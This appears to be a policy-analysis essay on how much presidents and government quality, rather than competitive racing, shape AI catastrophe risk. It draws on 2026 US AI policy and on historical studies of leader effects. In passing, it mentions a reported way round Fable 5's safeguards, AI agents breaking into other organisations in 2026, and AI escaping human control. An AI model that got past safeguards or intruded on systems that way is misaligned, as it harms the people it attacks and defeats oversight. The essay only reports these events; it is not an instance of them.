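The election may already have increased the pressure on companies to be open about accidents. Leading House Democrats had asked five developers to report any safety incident to Congress within 48 hours of detecting it. In November a company could refuse without much risk, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development, which lists five things he wants in a federal law.

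On 2 December, before the new Congress met, three federal cybersecurity bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted industry and government to upgrade their systems faster. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the call for a rapid switch to encryption that quantum computers couldn't break.

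Almost any government would have responded roughly this way. Companies also had strong reasons to cooperate, because their own systems depend on encryption. A president makes much less difference to the outcome when everyone already wants the same thing.

### What differed between Biden and Trump, and what events forced

Trump had promised less control over AI than Biden, but by the summer of 2026 his administration was deciding when leading models could go on general sale, which Biden's never did. Biden's order contained a mandatory duty and Trump's a voluntary framework, so comparing the orders alone would give the wrong impression of which administration exercised more control.

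The Biden and Trump approaches differed most in how far anyone could hold them to account. Biden's reporting rule was public and applied to every developer above the same threshold. Trump's officials relied on requests and a letter to one company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the hearing with Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters rather than rules that apply equally to everyone. When a Republican asked about the bureau's priorities, Kessler said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

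Much stayed the same under both presidents, including the rivalry with China, some form of chip controls and the lack of a comprehensive AI law. The centre that Kessler pointed to succeeded the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration set up. Neither president limited how fast companies could make their models more capable, which is the part of the race that worries people most.

Events also explain part of what looks like policy. This table separates the two for four events of 2026. The middle column is a judgment, because nobody knows what another president would have done:

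| Event | What most presidents would probably have done | What this administration chose |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos turned out to be very good at finding software flaws | Arrange early access for officials and defenders | A voluntary framework, with 30 days instead of 90 |
| Someone reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Press Anthropic to investigate and fix it | A licence requirement for every foreign user |
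| AI agents broke into other organisations | Ask for outside checks on developers | An accord that nobody can enforce |
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption | Warn people and speed up the replacement | The same |

The case of Fable 5 is the most doubtful, because another government might also have restricted Anthropic's models, though a president could reasonably have waited for better evidence. With encryption, there was little to argue about, and the choice of leader probably made hardly any difference.

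### Governments with fewer levers

Other governments had to influence the same companies without American export law or the Pentagon's budget. Of these, the European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The same rules apply to every company that sells in Europe, including Chinese companies.

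Most of the leading American developers signed a code of practice on how to comply with the EU's AI Act a year before the Commission could fine anyone, but Meta refused. Signing was fairly easy for companies that already tested their models and published safety policies. The Commission's powers were only four months old by December 2026, so it's too early to tell whether they will change what the reluctant companies do. A developer that finds the rules too demanding can also launch late in Europe, or not at all, and keep training elsewhere.

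Britain's AI Security Institute can't fine anyone or block a release. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and it is useful to them because it has expertise that few other governments have. Its existence has probably changed how much outside testing happens, but it is less clear whether the tests change what companies release. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal way around Fable 5's safeguards, so in that case the testing seems to have supported a decision to launch. Lutnick's letter arrived no more than two weeks later. Britain had no say in it, and British customers lost the model along with everyone else.

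Most of the leading AI companies are based in California. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published such policies before the law existed. The reporting requirement changed more, because companies would often prefer to keep accidents private.

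California's law doesn't set a minimum level of safety, however, and a company may rewrite its policy as long as it publishes the new version. Anthropic did so less than two months after the law took effect, dropping one of the most important commitments any developer had made, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

New York's law on advanced models, the RAISE Act, doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it can't have done much yet beyond making companies prepare. National Law Review lists Illinois, New York and California among the states whose laws will continue to set the minimum companies must meet. It's hard to point to a model that a developer has delayed or redesigned because of New York's or Illinois's law. These laws could become more important after the midterms, because Democrats generally want federal rules to add to state laws instead of replacing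 them.

The federal government has taken state AI laws seriously enough to try to limit them. The law firm Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan draft bill in 2026 that would have temporarily overridden some of them, and says the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law. A company has little reason to sue over a law that only requires what it already does, so the lawsuit is evidence that states can impose real burdens on AI companies. But the Colorado law is about discrimination by algorithms, so the lawsuit doesn't show that states have yet slowed the AI race.

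## What history shows about how much leaders and government quality matter

Two presidents in three years are a very small sample. History offers many more leaders to compare, but it's hard to tell how much they mattered, a problem the political scientist Robert Jervis examined in *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (2013). Countries don't pick their leaders at random. If a frightened country chooses an aggressive leader and then goes to war, the leader may be blamed for a war that the fear would have caused anyway.

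People who have worked closely with leaders tend to think leaders matter. Dyson quotes Henry Kissinger, who as a professor thought impersonal forces shaped history but changed his mind once he saw politics in practice. But Kissinger spent years advising presidents, which gave him an obvious reason to believe that presidents and their advisers are important.

### When a person in office can make a difference

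In the 1960s, Fred Greenstein, who studied the personalities of American presidents, divided the problem of whether a leader matters into two questions. Would events have gone differently if the leader had acted differently? And would someone else in the same job have acted differently? A leader has an effect only if the answer to both is yes.

Greenstein thought a leader's actions can change events only if the situation is open enough for one person to alter it, the leader is in the right position to do so, and the leader has the skill to use that position. Whether someone else would have acted differently depends on how much choice the situation leaves. Dyson's point about routine business and obvious emergencies comes from Greenstein. Jervis compared such an emergency to a burning room, which everyone runs out of.

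An American president is in a good position to influence AI, because most of the leading companies and their data centres are in the United States. The president also has plenty of choice about what to do, since people still disagree about how dangerous AI is. But if AI systems escape human control, or if dangerous models become cheap enough for anyone to train, even an excellent president may be unable to change much.

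Timing could therefore matter as much as who holds office. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* argues that small early choices by leaders can lead to very different outcomes. Its example is Al Gore, who would probably have gone to war in Afghanistan but not in Iraq if he had become president in 2000. This fits Greenstein's conditions, because almost any president would have gone after the September 2001 attackers, while invading Iraq was a choice.

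### Leaders who skipped the usual career

Even when a situation leaves a lot of choice, all the people who could plausibly be in charge may want much the same thing. In his book *Indispensable*, Gautam Mukunda uses the way institutions select leaders to explain when these people are likely to differ. LeadershipNow's *Do Leaders Really Matter?* (2012) summarises his argument.

Someone who rises slowly through a party or an army has to satisfy many people, who tend to reject candidates who are too unusual. Those who reach the top resemble each other, so it matters little which of them gets the job. But wealth, fame, charisma or a powerful family can help someone skip most of this filtering. Such leaders are more likely to do things none of their rivals would have done, and far more likely to succeed or fail dramatically.

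Donald Trump had never held public office before he became president in 2017, while Joe Biden had spent 36 years in the Senate and eight as vice president. Mukunda's theory therefore predicts that Trump's AI policy would differ more than Biden's from what other plausible presidents would have done, but not whether it would be better or worse. The letter that took Fable 5 off the market fits this prediction, since the Commerce Department had never used its powers so broadly, but two presidents are too few to really test the theory.

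Xi Jinping rose through the Chinese Communist Party over decades, so the other people who might have led China were probably fairly similar to him at the time. But this filtering affects only who gets the job, and doesn't restrain a leader who later gathers more power, as Xi has done.

The theory also applies to AI companies. LeadershipNow describes the military's filters as strict and entrepreneurship's as very loose, since anyone can become an entrepreneur by deciding to. The founders who run AI companies might therefore differ from one another more than the officials who regulate them do.

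Choosing an unusual leader makes more sense when a country can undo mistakes. Voters can remove a leader whose economic policy fails, and other countries can copy a policy that works, so experiments can be worthwhile even if half of them go badly. Nobody could undo an AI catastrophe in this way. A leader who is equally likely to cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10% or to raise it to 30% leaves the average risk at 20%, and if a catastrophe happens, voters may not have another election in which to correct their choice.

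### Deaths in office

In January 1762, Prussia was close to defeat when one of its main enemies, Empress Elizabeth of Russia, died. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick the Great of Prussia and took Russia out of the war. In *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, Byman and Pollack (2001) argue that European history would look very different without the peculiarities of one man and one woman.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used leaders' deaths from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes to estimate how much leaders affect economic growth. The timing of these deaths has nothing to do with politics or the state of the economy. Voters and generals, by contrast, often remove leaders when the economy is doing badly, so if growth then recovers, the new leader may not be the reason.

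Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken collected data on the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these leaders, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken left out 28 who were assassinated, because an assassin may be reacting to conditions in the country. They left out another 20 because they lacked growth data or because the death came too soon after another leader's. That left 57 deaths, most of them from illness.

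Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person over the five years before each leader's death with average growth over the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from one period to the next anyway, so they checked whether it changed more around these deaths than usual. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than it would have been if leaders made no difference.

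They used this extra variance to estimate how much a better leader is worth. Growth in these countries typically varied by about 6 percentage points from year to year, and each comparison covered five years on either side of the death. If successive leaders are no more alike than any other two leaders, a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than roughly five out of six leaders, raises growth by √(0.31 × 6² ÷ 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, the economy would be about 16% larger than under an average leader.

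The evidence that leaders affect growth is good, though not overwhelming. If leaders didn't matter, the chance of a result at least this strong would be 6% on one statistical test and 2% on another. Poor growth didn't predict leaders' deaths. As a check, Jones and Olken moved the date of each death five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

On average, growth did not change after a leader died, since some countries lost a good leader and others a bad one. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, income shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. These are among the most dramatic cases, and in many others growth hardly changed.

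Jones and Olken found that, among 29 autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average added 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth, which Jones and Olken think is because parties, legislatures and other institutions limit what democratic leaders can do. Autocrats without political parties had particularly strong effects, although there were only nine of them. Jones and Olken found no effect among 15 autocrats in countries with parties.

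Who is president of the United States may matter more for AI than this result suggests. Growth in a democracy depends on millions of people and on laws that a president can't change alone, but the letter about Fable 5 needed no vote in Congress, and other departments didn't review it. When a president can act on AI without anyone's permission, a democracy may be closer to the autocracies in this study. The study also has little direct evidence about American presidents, because the only American death on Jones and Olken's list is Franklin Roosevelt's in 1945.

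Their results on war are probably more relevant to AI risk than those on growth. They found no unusual changes in armed conflict after leaders died, but wars are rare, so they may have missed an effect. Murrill's *Prof. Ben Jones asks, ‘Do leaders matter?’* describes their later study of assassination attempts from 1875 to 2004. They found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy, and could change the intensity of small conflicts.

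An AI catastrophe would be rarer than a war. Small differences in annual economic growth under different leaders can add up over a decade, but the outcome with AI may depend on one or two decisions. A leader who manages an economy well might still get those decisions wrong.

### Separating leadership from luck

Few leaders die in office, so Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that uses every leader. They measure how much of the variation in growth seems to depend on who was in charge. Then they shuffle the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping each leader's tenure the same length, and measure again.

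If a country's economy grew by 4% in each of one leader's two years and by 1% in her successor's only year, the two leaders would seem to explain all the variation in growth. If we put the successor first but left the growth figures in place, he would get credit for a year of 4% growth, she would get one year of 4% and one of 1%, and the leaders would explain only a quarter of the variation. If, across many countries, the real order of leaders explains more of the variation than nearly all the shuffled orders do, the difference probably isn't luck.

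Shuffling matters because leaders can seem important when they aren't. In Berry and Fowler's data on large American cities, mayors seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth. But when the researchers shuffled the mayors into the wrong years, they still seemed to explain 61%. A city that is doing well usually keeps doing well for several years, so whoever is mayor during that time looks good.

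National leaders passed the test. Using data from 1876 to 2010, Berry and Fowler found that the real order explained more of the variation in growth than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffled versions. Leaders accounted for about 24% of the variation within countries. The estimated effects are very close to Jones and Olken's:

| Extra growth per year from a leader one standard deviation better than average | Jones and Olken | Berry and Fowler |
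|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Autocracies | 2.1 points | 2 points |
| Countries that changed between autocracy and democracy | – | 1.5 points |
| Democracies | None detected | None detected |

Berry and Fowler found less evidence that leaders matter at lower levels of government. American governors seemed to affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not incomes or employment. These effects hardly changed when Berry and Fowler accounted for the governor's party, so they were mostly due to differences between individual governors. They found no evidence that mayors affected incomes, employment or crime.

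Berry and Fowler also found little evidence that chief executives affect how well their companies perform, as measured by outcomes such as cash flow, investment and returns. A chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic could have little effect on these outcomes and still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

In most of these settings, the test reliably detects leader effects only if they account for at least about 15% of the variation. It also compares only people who got the job. Berry and Fowler point out that democracies may be better at choosing competent leaders, in which case the winners would perform similarly even though a random citizen would do much worse. This is close to Mukunda's idea of filtering.

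Researchers still disagree about how much leaders matter in democracies. Berry and Fowler report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that leaders' effects on growth vary at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) also estimated each leader's contribution separately, but few of the estimates were statistically significant, so it is hard to tell which leaders were good for growth.

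Economists have decades of growth figures and still struggle to identify good leaders after the fact. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to elect a president who will handle AI well, because voters would have to identify that person beforehand, for a danger that has no track record.

### Former rebels and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons resemble advanced AI more than economic growth does. Few countries have tried to build them, and those that did usually worked in secret and with rivals in mind. Most theories explain nuclear programmes by a country's circumstances, such as the threats it faces. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) asked whether a leader's earlier life also matters.

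Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, and recorded which had taken part in a rebellion against a government before taking power. They expected former rebels to want nuclear weapons more than other leaders did. Rebels have often fought for independence and may not trust another country's promise to protect them. They have also taken a large risk and succeeded, which could make them too confident about taking another.

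Only 41 of the leaders, in 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz compared former rebels with other leaders, allowing for differences in wealth, neighbours, alliances, civilian nuclear deals and membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated that, in otherwise average circumstances, a former rebel who had just taken office had almost a 25% chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4% for other new leaders. The longer leaders go without starting a programme, the less likely they are to start one.

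In *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), a summary of the research, Fuhrmann and Horowitz apply their model to Ukraine in 1994, when it was giving up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. The model gives Ukraine a 9% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons under its actual president, Leonid Kuchma, who had never been a rebel, and a 38% chance if a former rebel had been president.

Rebel leaders and the pursuit of nuclear weapons may simply have the same causes. A country that has just been through a civil war or an occupation may be more likely both to choose a rebel as its leader and to want the bomb. To test this, Fuhrmann and Horowitz controlled for recent civil wars and for leaders who came to power in coups, compared different leaders of the same country, and matched rebels with non-rebels in similar situations. In another test, they counted only decisions to start a programme,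 since a leader who inherits one faces a different choice. The link between rebel leaders and the pursuit of nuclear weapons remained in every test.

These checks make the result more convincing, but it still rests on a small number of programmes. Many of the leaders on the list also belonged to the same generation and took part in the same struggle. Fuhrmann and Horowitz count all seven French leaders who pursued the bomb as rebels, including Charles de Gaulle, who had fought the German occupation in a regular uniform. They report that leaving out the French leaders doesn't change the result much.

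Classifying leaders can be difficult in this kind of research. *Why Leaders Fight*, by Horowitz and two colleagues, covers more than 2,400 leaders. Serwer's (2016) review of the book, *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, complains that its data assign responsibility for starting the Bosnian war to Croatia's Franjo Tudjman and little to Serbia's Slobodan Milosevic. The book also finds that former rebels are more likely to start wars, but a leader's past can shift the odds a lot and still be a poor guide to what one person will do. José Figueres Ferrer, for example, led a rebellion in Costa Rica and went on to abolish the country's army.

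Every country that pursued nuclear weapons had a former rebel in charge at some point during the effort, except the United States and Britain. These exceptions are important for AI. The two countries started the nuclear race under Roosevelt and Churchill, neither of whom the study counts as a rebel, because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. So a leader's background may help explain which countries join a race later, but it is less useful for explaining what the leading countries do.

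Nuclear programmes also depended more on leaders' support than AI development does. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that made a serious, sustained effort to build the bomb without its leader's support. AI companies started building advanced models without asking any president, and they will carry on if the president does nothing. A leader who doesn't want superintelligence therefore has to stop private companies that are already trying to build it, while a leader who didn't want nuclear weapons could usually decide not to start a programme.

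The research on former rebels may be more useful for predicting which leaders would accept an agreement to pause AI. If former rebels seek nuclear weapons partly because they distrust promises of protection, leaders with similar attitudes might also refuse to rely on a rival's promise to pause. Better inspections would help, because these leaders wouldn't have to rely on the promise alone.

### Trust, corruption and COVID-19

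The quality of a government depends on more than its leader. Almost every government faced COVID-19 at about the same time, which makes the pandemic a rare chance to compare them.

Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared COVID-19 infections across 177 countries in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They estimated how many people had caught the virus by the end of September 2021, including people who had never taken a test. They then adjusted for factors outside a government's immediate control, such as wealth and the seasons, and looked for features of countries associated with fewer infections.

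Trust in government, trust between people, and low government corruption were associated with fewer COVID-19 infections. Assuming that trust was the cause, Bollyky and colleagues calculated that the world would have had about 13% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do. It would have had about 40% fewer if they had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do.

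Measures of state capacity did much worse. Official scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful link with infection rates. One of these indices had ranked the United States first in 2019. The researchers also found no link with general government effectiveness, universal health care or democracy.

Capacity may still matter, because the scores could have measured plans and laboratories rather than how well officials would use them. Trust could also be partly a result of good government, since people have more reason to trust officials who have treated them well. High-trust countries differ from low-trust ones in many other ways, so raising trust might not have prevented as many infections as the calculation suggests.

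In a pandemic, a government needs millions of people to stay at home, wear masks and get vaccinated. To slow AI, it mainly needs a handful of companies to obey, and inspectors can check whether they do. Trust between ordinary people, which had the largest estimated effect on infections, probably matters much less for AI. Government capacity probably matters more, because a government that can't measure how capable a model is can't enforce a limit on it.

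The effect of corruption seems more likely to carry over to AI. If companies think that officials favour their friends, they have less reason to believe that a rule will also bind their rivals. The poor performance of the preparedness scores is also a warning about how to judge governments on AI, because a country can have a safety institute, a testing framework and a task force and still fail to act when a dangerous model appears.

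Governments also had time to learn during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the virus came in waves and a country that handled the first one badly could do better in the next. The dangers of AI might give similar warnings, as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 arguably did. But if governments can't recover from the first real loss of control, they have to be ready beforehand, and researchers won't be able to compare 177 countries afterwards to find out what worked, as they did for COVID-19.

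### Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Nixon did this during the Cold War, without any agreement with the rival Soviet Union.

The United States lost fairly little by giving up its biological weapons. They were slow and unpredictable, and a disease might spread to the side that released it. The country could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that leads in an expensive technology also has little reason to develop a cheap alternative that others can copy, and Nixon's advisers worried that American research would show poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

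This was clearly an effect of government, but it's less clear that Nixon himself made the difference. The most likely alternative to him was Hubert Humphrey, who narrowly lost the 1968 election and had supported arms control for years. Criticism in Congress was growing, and Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, pressed for a review of the weapons. Humphrey might well have made the same decision. But Republicans might have accused him of weakness, a charge that was harder to make against Nixon, and two earlier presidents, Kennedy and Johnson, had kept the programme going.

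Nixon's decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and possession of these weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

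Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues thought the United States was just hiding its programme better. Nixon's decision was sincere, but without inspections it didn't convince the Soviets, whose trust mattered most.

Even so, the United States was probably better off. It no longer ran the risk of an accident with its own weapons, and it lost little military power. In terms of the racing models, Nixon could hold back because the prize was small. American and Chinese leaders generally think the prize in AI is much larger, though James Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons suggests they may be overestimating it.

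Two other differences make the case less encouraging. The leak in Sverdlovsk killed people near the laboratory, but an AI that escaped control in one country could harm everyone, including people in a country that had stopped building such systems. Discovering cheating slowly would also be far more dangerous with AI. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its programme for most of two decades without gaining a decisive advantage, but in Gan's model, a country that cheated on an AI pause could catch up within a year.

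Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons has lasted, unlike Biden's order on AI. The army had destroyed the weapons by 1973, and the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention in 1974. A later president who wanted biological weapons would have had to break or leave the treaty and rebuild the stocks. A pause in AI would be much easier to reverse, because the companies would still have their chips, trained models and skilled staff.

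## How the influence could be estimated

Nixon could give up biological weapons without losing much because they offered the United States only a small advantage. If the advantage had been larger, the same decision might have hurt the country more and achieved less. What a government can achieve depends on how strong the competition is, so no single number can measure how much government matters compared with competition.

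### Why the order matters

Take an example with invented numbers. A country has either a poor or a good government and faces either strong or weak rivalry. The table gives the probability of catastrophe in each case:

| | Poor government | Good government |
|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry | 40% | 30% |
| Weak rivalry | 25% | 10% |

Having a good government instead of a poor one lowers the risk by 10 percentage points when rivalry is strong and by 15 when it is weak. Having weak rivalry instead of strong rivalry lowers the risk by 15 points under a poor government and by 20 under a good one.

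Suppose a country goes from the worst case to the best, and the risk falls by 30 points. If we improve the government first, government accounts for 10 points and rivalry for 20. If we weaken the rivalry first, each accounts for 15. Government's share is therefore either a third or a half, depending only on which we change first. Similarly, in Gan's model, competition for the prize accounted for 91% or 39% of the danger from racing, depending on what he removed first.

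One solution is to average over both orders, which gives government 12.5 points and rivalry 17.5. These averages add up to 30 and treat both causes alike. A good government alone removes 10 points and weak rivalry alone removes 15, so the other 5 appear only when a country has both. Averaging splits those 5 points equally, but this is only a convention, because we can't determine how many of them belong to each cause.

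The table also assumes that government doesn't affect rivalry. Suppose a good government has a 20% chance of turning strong rivalry into weak rivalry, and a poor one has no chance. The average risk under the good government is then 26% (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10), so it lowers the risk by 14 percentage points instead of 10.

### How much each could realistically change

The averages compare the best government with the worst and the weakest rivalry with the strongest, but few elections offer such a wide choice. Suppose the governments a country could plausibly get span 80% of the range from poor to good, while rivalry could plausibly change by 30% of the range from strong to weak. If risk changes evenly along both scales and the other factor stays around the middle, government changes the risk by 10 points (0.8 × 12.5) and rivalry by about 5 (0.3 × 17.5). If we swap the two percentages, government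 changes it by about 4 points and rivalry by 14. People who accept every number in the table can therefore disagree about which factor matters more, because they may expect each to vary by different amounts.

We can put government quality and competitive pressure on one scale by asking how far each might move over a set period, such as the next presidential term. For each factor, we choose a low value that it has a one in ten chance of falling below and a high value that it has a one in ten chance of exceeding. We then estimate how much the risk changes between those values and compare the results for the two factors. The studies of economic growth used a similar method when they measured the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average.

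A donor needs a different measure, the risk removed per dollar, because a factor can vary a lot without anyone being able to influence it. If $10 million could move government 2% of the way from poor to good, or rivalry 0.5% of the way from strong to weak, spending it on government would remove about 0.25 points of risk, compared with about 0.09 for rivalry. The donor should then work on government, even though rivalry has the larger effect in the table.

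### An estimate of the leader effect

A voter wants to know how much one election changes the probability of catastrophe. We can estimate this by multiplying four numbers:

- Timing: the chance that the decisive choices about AI fall within the leader's term.
- Difference: the chance that, if they do, this leader would choose differently from the likeliest alternative.
- Follow-through: the chance that a different choice takes effect, which requires officials to carry it out, courts to allow it and companies to obey.
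- Risk removed: how many percentage points the choice takes off the probability of catastrophe if it takes effect, after rivals have responded.

Here are three illustrative sets of values:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Difference | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Follow-through | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Risk removed | 2 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Leader effect | 0.008 points | 0.75 points | 7.7 points |

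In the middle case, the election has about a one in 133 chance of deciding whether there is a catastrophe. That is a small probability in a forecast, but a very large one for something voters can influence. The chance is one in 12,500 in the low case and one in 13 in the high case.

Each number has to be estimated as if the conditions before it hold. For example, two presidents might disagree about AI in quiet times but act the same way in an obvious emergency. If the decisive choices are likely to come in an emergency, the value for difference should be low, however much the candidates disagree during the campaign.

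The highest result is 960 times the lowest, although the high value for each question is only 4 to 10 times the low one. Two reasonable people who disagree moderately about each question can therefore disagree about whether the election hardly matters for AI or matters more than almost anything else.

The range from 0.008 to 7.7 is wider than our real uncertainty should be, because we multiplied all the low values together to get one end and all the high values to get the other. If the errors in the four numbers are independent, some will usually cancel out. Combining the errors on a logarithmic scale, which suits numbers that we multiply, gives a range of very roughly 0.07 to 2.5 points.

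But the errors may not be independent. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly will probably also expect the decisive choices to come in the next term, and may think the danger is greater. Both beliefs raise the estimate. Fast progress would also leave officials less time to carry out a decision, which lowers the estimate.

The same calculation can be done for rivalry. Suppose there is again a 50% chance that the decisive choices fall in the president's term, and a 20% chance that rivalry weakens by then for reasons no president controls, such as a foreign competitor running short of chips. Multiplying these chances by the average of 17.5 points from the earlier table gives 1.75 points, compared with 0.75 for the leader. These numbers are also invented, but the two results can be compared because they measure the same thing.

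### When the leader makes things worse

So far the estimate assumes that a different choice is a better one. A harmful choice enters the calculation with a minus sign. Suppose the 30% chance of a difference consists of a 20% chance that the leader chooses better than the alternative and a 10% chance that the leader chooses worse, with 10 points at stake either way. The leader effect is then 0.25 points instead of 0.75:

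0.5 × (0.2 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 10) = 0.25

Harmful choices may also take effect more easily, because presidents can often cancel a safeguard faster than they can build one. Trump, for example, revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. If harmful choices take effect 90% of the time and helpful ones still 50%, the leader effect falls to 0.05 points. If the harmful choice also adds 15 points of risk instead of 10, the effect falls to about −0.18 points, and a voter who cares only about this risk should prefer the other candidate.

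A result near zero can therefore mean either that the leader hardly matters or that the leader could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and the two nearly cancel out. In the case that gives 0.05 points, the possible benefit is worth 0.5 points and the possible harm 0.45. Reporting both figures is useful because a law that made the harmful choice harder would be worth far more than 0.05 points.

### Reasoning about what would have happened

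We can't observe whether another leader would have chosen differently, so we have to argue for an answer. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) explains that, to show that one thing caused another, a researcher without an experiment can compare real cases or imagine a case in which the supposed cause was missing. Too few presidents have dealt with advanced AI for us to compare real cases, so we need imagined ones.

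Fearon wants researchers to describe the imagined case explicitly and support its outcome with relevant facts and with general principles that have some independent credibility. He also wants them to check that the imagined change is "cotenable" with the rest of the story, meaning that it wouldn't alter something else that affects the outcome.

He illustrates this with the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that the war would have been much less likely if European leaders hadn't believed so strongly in attacking first. Scott Sagan objected that countries with purely defensive plans couldn't have threatened anyone on behalf of their allies, which might have encouraged other wars. If Sagan is right, we can't remove the belief and leave everything else in 1914 as it was.

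The question "What if the United States and China weren't rivals?" has the same problem. Without the rivalry, there might have been no chip controls, less money for AI and different politicians in power. Fearon expects specific decisions to be easier to study than causes as big as nationalism, because we can sometimes imagine a different decision without changing much else.

The commerce secretary's letter of June 2026 is a decision of this kind. If he had not sent it, OpenAI would probably have gone ahead with its planned open launch of GPT-5.6, about 12 days before the actual wide release, unless the government had made the same request without the letter to back it.

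That tells us about one decision, though, and estimating the leader effect requires imagining a bigger change. If Harris had won in 2024, 17 months of other events would also have been different. Biden's order would probably have stayed in force, and the Pentagon might never have fallen out with Anthropic. Biden's officials had generally exempted emerging technologies from the rules the letter relied on, so Harris's officials would have been less likely to send a similar letter. But they might have asked Anthropic for a delay in some other way. We can be fairly confident that the method would have been different, but we can say very little about how the risk would have changed.

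Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, adds that an imagined case should change history as little as possible. A close election is ideal, because a few different votes could have produced another leader while leaving the rest of the world the same. But even then, what that leader would have done can be hard to predict. Levy describes a study by Frank Harvey which concluded that Al Gore probably would have invaded Iraq, contrary to the common view. Harvey looked at Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence. Other scholars dispute his conclusion. If they can't agree about Gore after so much research, we should be modest about predicting what Harris would have done about AI.

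Long chains of events make this worse. If a prediction needs five steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole chain has only a 33% chance. Events may also return to their old course after a change. A Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 supposedly led the United States to escalate the Vietnam War, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because if you miss one, another soon comes along. The same may be true of AI policy. If officials hadn't intervened in June 2026, the break-ins by AI agents in July might have made them intervene anyway, in which case the letter would have changed events for only a few weeks.

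We can also use Fearon's method to rank two causes, but we need to imagine at least two cases, one with only the first cause and one with only the second. Fearon's example is John Mueller, who argued that the great powers would have stayed at peace after 1945 even without nuclear weapons, partly because rich countries had become more peaceable. To show that this change mattered more than nuclear weapons, Mueller would also have had to consider a world with nuclear weapons and less peaceable countries, which he didn't do explicitly.

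For AI, the two cases are a good government in a fierce race and a poor government with no race. In the example above, the risk is 30% in the first case and 25% in the second. Someone who says that competition matters more than government has to explain why the second case would be safer, not just how dangerous a race is.

### Forecasts conditional on who governs

Another method is to ask forecasters what will happen if each candidate wins. *2024 Electoral Consequences* (2024) was a series of 35 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus about the effects of a Trump or Harris victory. It was meant to show where the election would matter most and least. The difference between the two forecasts for a question looks like a leader effect.

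Some forecasts of this kind have been about AI, but they were too small to be very informative. In Manifold's *If Trump wins, who will be the White House's important AI policy officials in 2025?*, people bet play money on six names. At one point, with four traders, the market gave five of them a 37% chance each and Elon Musk 22%. Manifold later settled the bets in favour of Lynne Parker and Michael Kratsios and against the other four. Musk's lower odds were therefore justified, but the two correct names had the same odds as three incorrect ones. The question also covered only a Trump victory, so it couldn't be used to compare the presidential candidates.

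Manifold's *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform ...?* is more relevant to whether leaders would choose differently, because it predicts whether anyone will campaign for a state takeover of AGI or a pause. In April 2025 it stood at 16%, with 18 traders. But it counts anyone who takes part in a major party's primary debate, so even a certain "yes" would be weak evidence about the likely winners.

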